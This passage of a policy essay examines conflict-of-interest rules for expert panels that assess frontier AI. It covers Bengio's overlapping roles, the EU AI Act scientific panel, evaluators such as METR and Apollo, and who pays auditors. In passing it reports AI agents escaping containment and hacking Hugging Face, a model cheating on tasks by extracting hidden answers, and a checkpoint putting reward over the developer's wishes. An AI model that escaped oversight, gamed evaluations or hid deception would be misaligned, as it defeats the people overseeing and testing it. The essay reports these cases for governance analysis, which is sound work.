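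Bengio founded Mila. The government awarded the contract without competition, and the first reason in its notice was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Kahl acknowledges that there was a practical case for this, since the writers had to answer to the chair and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that British procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked if they would release it, in full or in summary, the minister answered that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

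Kahl also examines a research grant to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero. In October 2026, answering another question in the Lords, a minister said the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff and overheads. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The minister added that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", which removes the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped choose his own project for funding.

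The question also covered what interests board members had declared and whether anyone had recused themselves, but the answer did not. Advisers who don't choose the winning proposals may still influence what a programme funds, and this board's task was to guide the direction of the research. The programme published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so it is unclear whether the advisers helped write the call. Kahl presents these as questions for the government, "not allegations against the scientist", and nothing in the record he describes suggests that Bengio concealed anything. The government had announced the LawZero project and named him as the founder.

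The UN panel elected him on 3 March 2026. His last documented term as chair of the safety report ended on 31 March, and Kahl found no renewal. Going by those dates, he led both international assessments for four weeks. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

None of these posts gives him a financial stake in a frontier developer, which is what most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to detect. But governments may treat several assessments as separate opinions when the same person helped shape them. If the UN panel and the safety report reach the same conclusion, a minister in State B might reasonably ask how much the second adds to the first. The appointments may not be separate judgements either. When Britain named Bengio as chair, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl links this to what the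 sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which recognition attracts more recognition, but admits that outsiders can't distinguish it from several institutions independently choosing the best candidate.

Kahl asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving them, without assuming that another body has already checked. For the UN panel, that might mean asking a co-chair who has led another assessment to let colleagues judge how much weight that assessment deserves. A ban on multiple appointments would go further, but it would be a poor remedy because few scientists have both the technical standing and the trust of many governments.

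## The EU's panel: no employees of AI providers

The European Union (EU) bars employees of AI providers from its Scientific Panel of experts, to which Bengio also belongs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel helps the Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The four UN panel members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce would have had to resign from their jobs before applying to the EU panel.

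The panel deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and include those behind the best-known chatbots. According to the European Commission, the panel's main jobs are to warn of systemic risks (dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole), advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and support the national authorities that check AI products.

This work is much closer to judging compliance than the UN panel's work of summarizing research. An EU expert may have to advise whether a named company's model falls under the Act's strictest duties. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the expert may need to estimate how much computation was used, as the panel did in the dispute between State A and State B. The limit in that dispute was ten times higher. The Commission can also appoint a panel member to test a company's model,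 but it makes every binding decision itself.

### From a warning to an investigation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's powers and membership rules. The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. At least 31 of the 60 members have to vote for one. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Once the office has all the information it has asked for, it has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If the office acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to reduce the risk, and three panel members then advise on the measures.

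The panel can demand a company's records only through the Commission. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, first needs the support of 20 members. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the reply, and only for a limited time.

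If a case depended on confidential training logs, most of the members voting on an alert would rely on three colleagues' account of the evidence, so the choice of those three could matter more than the choice of the other 57.

For each task, the Commission picks a team of three from the 60 members after consulting the panel's chair. It considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members hear about a task beforehand and can volunteer for it. An expert whose laboratory has a Google grant could stay out of a task about Google and still work on one about Anthropic. The Commission can also keep a member away from sensitive material for security reasons without removing them from the panel. The regulation doesn't say whether a member's nationality can count as a security concern.

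The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative get only their expenses, which is an odd incentive in a body whose first duty is to issue alerts.

### What the rules ban

During the two-year term, an expert may not be employed by or have a contract with a "provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. The ban covers far more than frontier developers such as OpenAI. For example, a small firm that sells AI software to hospitals is also a provider, so its staff are ineligible.

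The ban on contracts is ambiguous. The regulation describes the relationship that experts may not have with AI providers as one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Those words might limit the ban to contracts that could have this effect, or they might explain why the Commission forbids all contracts. The first reading is more sensible, because a researcher who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with an AI provider, and banning all contracts would exclude nearly everyone who studies these models.

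The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) held candidates to a stricter version of the rule. It left out the qualifying words and applied the ban from the day of application. The deadline was 14 September 2025, more than eight months before the Commission announced the members. An engineer at a frontier developer who was willing to leave to join the panel would have had to resign before applying, with no assurance of being chosen and no salary if they were. This probably deterred some of the people who run large training jobs, whose knowledge is the scarcest.

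However, the rules include no cooling-off period. Someone who resigned from a developer on Friday 12 September could have applied before the deadline on Sunday. The regulation also does not stop members from joining a developer when their term ends. A member who hopes to do so has some reason to avoid offending a future employer, and a ban on current jobs does not remove that incentive. Members must report changes to their interests, including upcoming activities, so they should declare a job they have already accepted.

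The ban also applies to the expert personally. If an evaluation organisation has a contract to test a company's models, a scientist on its staff is arguably not a party to that contract. The same is true of a professor whose university has a research agreement with a developer. In both cases the Commission has to rely on disclosure.

The ban does not extend to government employees, though members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to the text of the AI Act on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission says that some members work in organisations linked to the public sector. Emilija Stojmenova Duh, the Slovenian member, was her country's minister for digital transformation until 2024. The EU wrote these rules to protect its regulators from companies, but a treaty between rival states would also have to protect its experts from the governments that employ them.

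### What experts only have to disclose

Applicants to the EU panel filled in a declaration of interests, which covers many ties that the rules allow. The Commission rejects an application if the declaration is incomplete.

| Tie | Rule | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Job with an AI provider | Ban | From application to the end of the term |
| Contract with an AI provider | Ban, with the ambiguity described above | From application to the end of the term |
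| Earlier job, consultancy, unpaid post or legal work | Disclosure | Past five years |
| Part in an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory board | Disclosure | Past five years |
| Research support for the expert or the expert's institution | Disclosure | Past five years |
| Investment of more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes | Disclosure | Current |
| Patents or other rights that the panel's work might affect | Disclosure | Current |
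| Expert testimony, or a post defending a position on AI | Disclosure | Past five years |
| Relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children or parents | Disclosure | No fixed period |

A final question covers anything else that might seem to undermine the expert's independence.

The rules can ban a small financial tie while requiring only disclosure of a larger one. An expert has to give up a €5,000 consultancy with a developer because it is a contract, but a former employee who kept €2 million of the same developer's shares only has to declare them. The Commission could turn that person down, and probably would, but no rule requires it to.

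The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of four technology companies can answer "no" to the question about shares despite having €36,000 at stake in the industry. The definition of close family leaves out siblings and unregistered partners. This is a real gap because many people in the field live with someone who works at another laboratory, although the final question should catch the most obvious cases.

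The question on research support, by contrast, is too broad, because it covers any support to "the research entity to which you belong". Professors at large universities may have to answer "yes" because of a company's gift to colleagues they have never met. Many honest experts will therefore declare something, and the Commission has to work out which ties matter.

The EU's guidance tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict and does not automatically disqualify them. Officials review the declarations and check public information, such as the applicant's publications. If they find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or restrict it. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, take no part in drafting an opinion, or abstain from discussion and voting on some items. The UN resolution does not set out a system of recusal.

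The Commission also publishes members' declarations, as Tucker and colleagues want the UN to do, so an outsider who thinks officials overlooked a conflict can point to the entry. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission may dismiss anyone who no longer meets the conditions. It can fill the place from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat, trying to keep the same balance of expertise, nationality and gender.

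### Sixty members from 37 countries

The regulation requires the panel to include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. The minimum applies only if a country has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60.

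| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| EU countries | 47 |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 |
| United States | 2 |
| Canada | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine | 1 each |

Eleven members come from outside the EU and EEA, one fewer than the maximum. All 27 EU countries have a member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, is the only EEA country without a member.

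A rule of one seat per country commits up to half the panel's seats before anyone compares candidates from different countries. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, criticised the national quotas before the appointments. It called for world-renowned researchers with a deep understanding of general-purpose models, and for independent evaluators with experience of uncovering such models' capabilities and risks. It suggested using the exception for expertise to leave some countries out. The Commission nevertheless found a member from every EU country.

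The quota has a political purpose. The panel also serves national authorities, and a government may trust its findings more if one of its own citizens took part. It is hard to measure how much expertise the panel lost to the quota without knowing who is on the reserve list. If several people there have trained large models, the panel lost a lot.

Nationality is again a poor guide to where people work. *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, announced the selection of Zhijing Jin, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko, the panel's Chinese, Egyptian and Ukrainian members. Mantas Mazeika holds one of Lithuania's two seats but works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. The panel therefore has stronger American links than its two American citizens suggest, and its one Chinese citizen does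 not link it to a Chinese developer.

The rules do not limit how many members may come from one institution. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on the panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five hold Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish nationality, so a nationality cap would not reveal the connection. Another ten members belong to or have ties with the European research network ELLIS, according to ELLIS (2026). Such links are normal in a specialised field and do not imply bias towards a company. But colleagues from one centre may share assumptions about which risks matter most, so a treaty body that wanted separate opinions would have to consider members' careers as well as their nationalities.

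### Former developers and evaluators

According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. At least three once worked for frontier developers: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. All three left within the past five years, so the declaration form covers those jobs. At least four others have worked at organisations that test AI models. Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix have been at Apollo Research, Adam Gleave at FAR.AI and Hjalmar Wijk at METR. Mazeika, at CAIS, has helped build a benchmark that measures how much models could help malicious users.

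These are minimum figures based on well-known careers, and checking the members' published biographies may raise them. Grants and shares can be checked in the declarations, though the thresholds make a simple count misleading. For example, ten members with research support might include nine whose universities received a company's money for an unrelated project and one whose own laboratory depends on it.

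The EU has shown that an appointing body can find 60 credible experts who do not work for AI companies, but not that it can find 60 who are also able to judge a disputed training run. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential work, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas include model testing, cybersecurity, and the measurement of training computation. The last covers methods for verifying a company's claims about computation, which State A and State B would need. But none of the eight requires experience of running large training jobs, and someone could qualify through work on discrimination or public health.

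The former developers only partly fill this gap. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI. Hilton did technical research on language models there but left in 2023, and Tuyls is best known for work on how several AI agents learn and interact. They will know how a developer operates, whom to ask and which internal documents ought to exist. That knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't cover what can go wrong on a cluster of 30,000 current chips.

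The regulation lets the panel obtain such knowledge without giving companies seats. If at least three members ask, the panel can hold a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders, and the Commission publishes the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. Companies also sit on a separate Advisory Forum with academics and civil society groups. Risto Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that one of the forum's two co-chairs works for the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. The forum resembles the industry council that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed for the UN. Company engineers can explain how their systems work, but they have no vote on whether to issue an alert.

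### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel received its first urgent task after four months in place. On 9 October 2026, the Commission called a special meeting about incidents that year in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the environments where the companies were testing or using them. In one case, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the meeting, members also discussed whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

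After the meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk notes that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

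Expertise helps even at this stage. A lawyer might ask a company to describe its "incidents" and get a list of those the company considers serious. Someone who has tested AI agents would also ask about failed attempts, runs that staff stopped by hand, and breaches discovered only later in old logs.

Experts can do less to resolve the legal dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation has raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on the day of the special meeting that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of a model. The panel can help establish what a model did and whether it was still being tested, but the Commission, and perhaps eventually a court, must decide what the law means.

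The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members began planning work on evaluations, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons of mass destruction. The Commission did not mention a qualified alert in its account of the meeting. Drafting questions is a fairly easy test of the panel's independence, because a member with a tie to OpenAI can suggest a good question without doing the company much harm. The conflict rules will matter more when three members have to judge whether the replies are adequate. At least two of the 60 used to work for one of the companies concerned, and the Commission will have to decide whether their knowledge of OpenAI is a reason to choose them or to leave them out.

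### Eliminating conflicts or managing them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to this approach nearly two years before the appointments. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it told the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators. The ICCL thought it impossible to "actively manage" conflicts (the AI Act's phrase) in such conditions, and urged the Commission to eliminate them. Experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

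In its letter, the ICCL says that if the panel is not objectively impartial, a company can go to court to challenge a decision that relied on it, and cites a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024 in which such a challenge succeeded. The company would not need to prove that the expert's tie had changed the result. The regulation gives companies no way to object to an expert before a task begins, so a judge might consider the expert's impartiality only after the Commission had acted on the advice. A short period for objections at the start would cost less than a court case.

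The ICCL is less convincing about the supply of experts. It quotes an American official who said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare, but tells the Commission it "will not find it difficult" to fill an excellent and impartial panel. Both could be true if publicly funded European academics have fewer company ties than others. But many leading AI researchers combine a university post with company work, and the Commission also had to find people in all 27 EU countries. A rule against every research grant would have excluded more candidates, perhaps including some of the few who had worked directly with developers' models.

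With its 2025 call for applicants, the Commission in effect answered the ICCL. It barred people with current jobs or contracts with AI providers, made other ties public, and let officials restrict members where necessary. According to the privacy notice attached to the call, publication lets outsiders scrutinise experts' interests, which the Commission considers necessary for public confidence. This is a reasonable answer if officials use their power to restrict members. The public can see what an expert declared, but the regulation does not require the Commission to explain why it accepted a tie or to say which tasks the expert must avoid.

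Other critics worry more about the evidence than about the experts. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, saying that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results.

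### A European panel for foreign companies

Virkkunen has acknowledged that the most capable models come from the United States and China, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU is therefore mostly regulating foreign companies with a panel it chose alone. Neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to the experts or had a formal chance to object to them. The panel's two American members and its Chinese member serve in a personal capacity.

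The EU doesn't need those governments' consent because it controls access to its own market. A company that wants to sell a model there has to answer the Commission's questions, whatever its home government thinks of the panel. The law's penalties include fines and removal from the market, and a company can challenge a decision it considers unfair in the EU's courts.

Foreign governments could still dismiss the panel's findings as European self-interest. Citizens of the EU and EEA hold 49 of the 60 seats, and The News International reports that EU governments are also discussing a digital tax that would fall mainly on large American technology companies. None of this makes the experts biased, but an unfriendly government could cite it as evidence that they are. The American government also opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation, as Virkkunen acknowledged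 in remarks that Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

A treaty body could adopt the EU's declaration form, public register of interests and task-by-task assignment of experts, but it could not give one side the Commission's role. If State A had those powers, it would choose all 60 experts, pick the three who read the company's records, and then rule on its own complaint. State B would have little reason to accept the result, even if every expert had done nothing wrong.

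## Independent evaluators and government AI institutes

Several members of the EU panel have worked for outside organisations that test developers' AI models, and a treaty body that excluded company staff would probably look for experts there too. The largest teams are at two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and at the British government's AI Security Institute. Together they have more than 150 technical staff, most of them in Britain or the United States. Some have examined unreleased models, which few university researchers can do, but they all depend on developers for access.

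### METR and Apollo Research

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, an economist on the technical staff. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

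METR is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they give it "significant" free use of their models, which Barnes has listed among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had previously written that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

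Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks developers for a fair market price, as auditors in older industries do. It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must recuse themselves from evaluating it.

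Apollo has about 37 staff, and its other sources of income have included a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy and a contract to build deception tests for the British institute. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it had raised venture capital to build tools for monitoring AI agents, and would offer the tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. A developer could therefore be both a customer for Apollo's software and the subject of its evaluation. Apollo keeps its product team separate and reserves board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, but its published conflict-of-interest rules do not mention product sales.

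A third evaluator, FAR.AI, takes a middle course. *We are committed to transparency* states that FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total revenue and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

METR's approach would leave a treaty panel with fewer conflicts of interest to explain. An Apollo employee's salary comes partly from the companies whose models the panel would judge, even if no single fee depends on the result. The EU evidently considered such a tie manageable, since two people on Apollo's current staff list sit on the EU's panel.

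### What evaluators get to see

Evaluators know a great deal about testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A treaty panel would need someone who could find the cheating and explain to two governments why the choice of method changed the estimate so much.

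The same evaluation shows the limits of outside testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood this review to be about trade secrets and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

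METR got better terms for a broader study in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but METR says they had no editorial control.

Developers are more reluctant to let outsiders examine training. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, three investigators working with METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. The investigators were some of the best-qualified outsiders available, but they could not examine what a panel on a disputed training run would need to examine first.

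In July 2026, Apollo proposed that outside evaluators also examine saved copies of a model from partway through training, then the training data, and finally the record of what the developer changed and why. It argued that a model might behave deceptively during training and then learn to hide it before the final tests. Apollo compared two such copies of an earlier version of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, the later copy favored whatever it believed would earn a high score over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the earlier copy.

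In November Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months examining training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. If other developers allow similar work, a treaty body could eventually find people outside the companies who have read the records of frontier training runs. They would still lack experience keeping 30,000 chips running, but the panel's job is more like reviewing records than operating a cluster.

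### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its institute in 2023. In 2025 the government put the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its senior people included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Staff are civil servants, so the government can delay or restrict some of the jobs they take after leaving, while most non-profits have no such rule. The institute also funds METR and has hired Apollo as a contractor, so a panel with one expert from each of the three would not have three independent opinions.

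A government's resources do not guarantee access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says OpenAI reported fixing a problem with safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for hacking. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's claim that the fix worked.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days.

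Accounts differ on why Burns was removed. The department thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment (Fortune, 2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms.

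If the Post is right, the government objected to one developer, not to developers' employees in general. A conflict-of-interest rule would have required checking whether Burns still had shares or obligations, and could have excluded him from decisions about Anthropic. Staying out of those decisions would have been difficult for a director, since testing Anthropic's models is a large part of the job, but much easier for one member of a panel.

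Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He had no such history with a frontier developer, but he resigned after three months. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the head of the government's standards agency took over temporarily. If a treaty had reserved a panel seat for the director of each country's institute, three people would have held the American seat in half a year.

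### Chinese counterparts

China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions that represents the country in international discussions on AI safety. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an industry ministry research body that tests AI products. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, publishes risk assessments of leading models.

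These organisations could supply experienced evaluators, but their ties differ from those of METR or Apollo. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, so it is both a developer and a tester. The academy's staff answer to a ministry. If a treaty body strictly banned company ties but ignored state ties, an American government would notice that most of these Chinese candidates were eligible while the rule might exclude Apollo's staff.

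### Ties that outlast a job

People who leave an AI developer often keep some connection with it, and evaluators who never worked for a developer may still depend on developers' goodwill. The usual remedies work better for some of these ties than for others.

| Tie | Best remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold shares | Sale, with recusal until then | Shares in a private company may be hard to sell |
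| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosure that it exists | The expert still can't speak freely without a release from the company |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Disclosure that it exists | The expert still can't criticise the company without a release |
| Grant from an investor in a developer | Disclosure, with recusal if the grant pays for much of the expert's work | The expert's employer may want another grant |
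| Hope of a job at a developer | Cooling-off period after serving on the panel | The expert needs an income in the meantime |
| Dependence on access to the next model | None of the four | Access must become a legal right |

When an expert owns shares in an AI company, selling them is a better remedy than recusal. An expert with shares in Anthropic could stay out of every case about Anthropic, but a finding that delays an OpenAI model could still make those shares more valuable. The expert would have to stay out of cases about close competitors too, and there are so few leading companies that this might rule out all of them. A treaty could make selling practical by requiring developers to let panel members sell their shares, or by having an independent trustee hold the shares until they can be sold.

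Confidentiality agreements stop experts from using knowledge that may be the main reason for their appointment, though they do not make the experts biased. A former engineer who knows that a company routinely leaves abandoned runs out of its logs may be unable to tell the other panel members. Waiting a year does not help if the duty of confidentiality has no end date. The company has to release the expert in writing, at least for closed meetings of the panel, and a government could make that release a condition of the company's licence.

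Non-disparagement agreements are worse, because they allow praise and forbid criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign one or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now holds one of the independent seats on Apollo's board, refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Someone bound by such an agreement should not judge the company at all until it releases them.

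Grants from investors are common. The philanthropic fund that supported Apollo, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. It also supports the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Opponents use links like these to allege conflicts of interest. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that some people saw a conflict because a White House adviser and the staff he recruited had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Disqualifying everyone who received such a grant would exclude a large share of the people who study AI risk full-time. Disclosure is usually enough, particularly if the fund has no say in the work and the expert has other sources of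 income.

A developer can benefit from an evaluator's dependence on access without making any threats, because an organisation that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will get the next model early, late or not at all. Declaring this dependence on a form does not remove it. The EU's AI Office can compel developers to supply information, so experts working for it have less reason to worry about being shut out. A treaty panel would need similar powers through the governments that joined.

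### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A dispute in 2024 and 2025 showed how secrecy can damage an evaluator even when nobody proves a result false. In November 2024, Epoch AI, whose estimates of training computation a treaty panel would probably use, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the first version of Epoch's paper did not mention this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know.

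On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The rest became public in January 2025, after a user of the internet forum LessWrong complained that contributors had not been told about this support. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had forbidden Epoch to disclose the funding or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

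| Who | What they knew before the o3 announcement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | That it had paid for the benchmark, and most of the questions and answers |
| Epoch's leaders | All the terms, which they could not disclose |
| Many contributing mathematicians | Their own problems, but not who was paying or who could see them |
| The public | The benchmark's published description, with no mention of OpenAI |

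Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. Epoch promised to be clearer with them in future about funding and access, and did not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that Epoch could check scores itself. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, using a different amount of computation and a different set of problems, so Epoch's result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

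Epoch AI still accepts money from AI companies but discloses this on its funding page, where it names Google as an example and mentions its partnership with OpenAI on the FrontierMath benchmark. An Epoch researcher could reasonably serve on a treaty panel after declaring those contracts. Nobody could have publicly declared the FrontierMath contract while it was secret, so a treaty body should refuse candidates whose employers have ties they are not free to disclose.

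AVERI has since helped try out a technical way to keep test questions from the company being tested. In a pilot with Google that ended in August 2026, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model both went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. Each side approved the code beforehand. The setup prevented Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

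The method is not ready for a dispute between rival states. According to MINT Research, the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fitted on one chip, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. Google's services also helped certify that the enclave was working properly, and a state would be unlikely to accept such a certificate from a rival's company. The method also would not show how much computation went into training.

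### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Miles Brundage, one of the former OpenAI staff on the EU panel, founded AVERI. When the institute launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free model use and donations from their other employees. METR would turn down those donations. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplied most of the institute's funding. Google did not pay for the pilot.

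Unpaid work will not support a profession of auditors. Experience in other industries suggests that AI companies can pay for audits but should not choose which auditors get the money.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

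Under the usual system, in which plants chose their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new system took that choice away from the plants and added rechecks, among other changes. It made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

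Research on credit ratings better isolates the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

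Neither industry is much like AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke the next day, but repeating an evaluation of a frontier model may take weeks and require the developer's help. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. If only three or four organisations in the world can evaluate frontier models, each will soon be evaluating the same developer again, no matter who assigns them.

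Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply similar lessons to AI. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. They also want an official body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Many of the 48 authors work for organisations that might do the audits and could benefit from demand for them, though the proposals would also restrict those organisations.

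In August, when asked about payment, Brundage suggested pooling money from the industry, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A new Illinois law sets a weaker rule, requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits themselves from 2028. A treaty could do better, because its secretariat would appoint the panel and could charge all licensed developers a fee.

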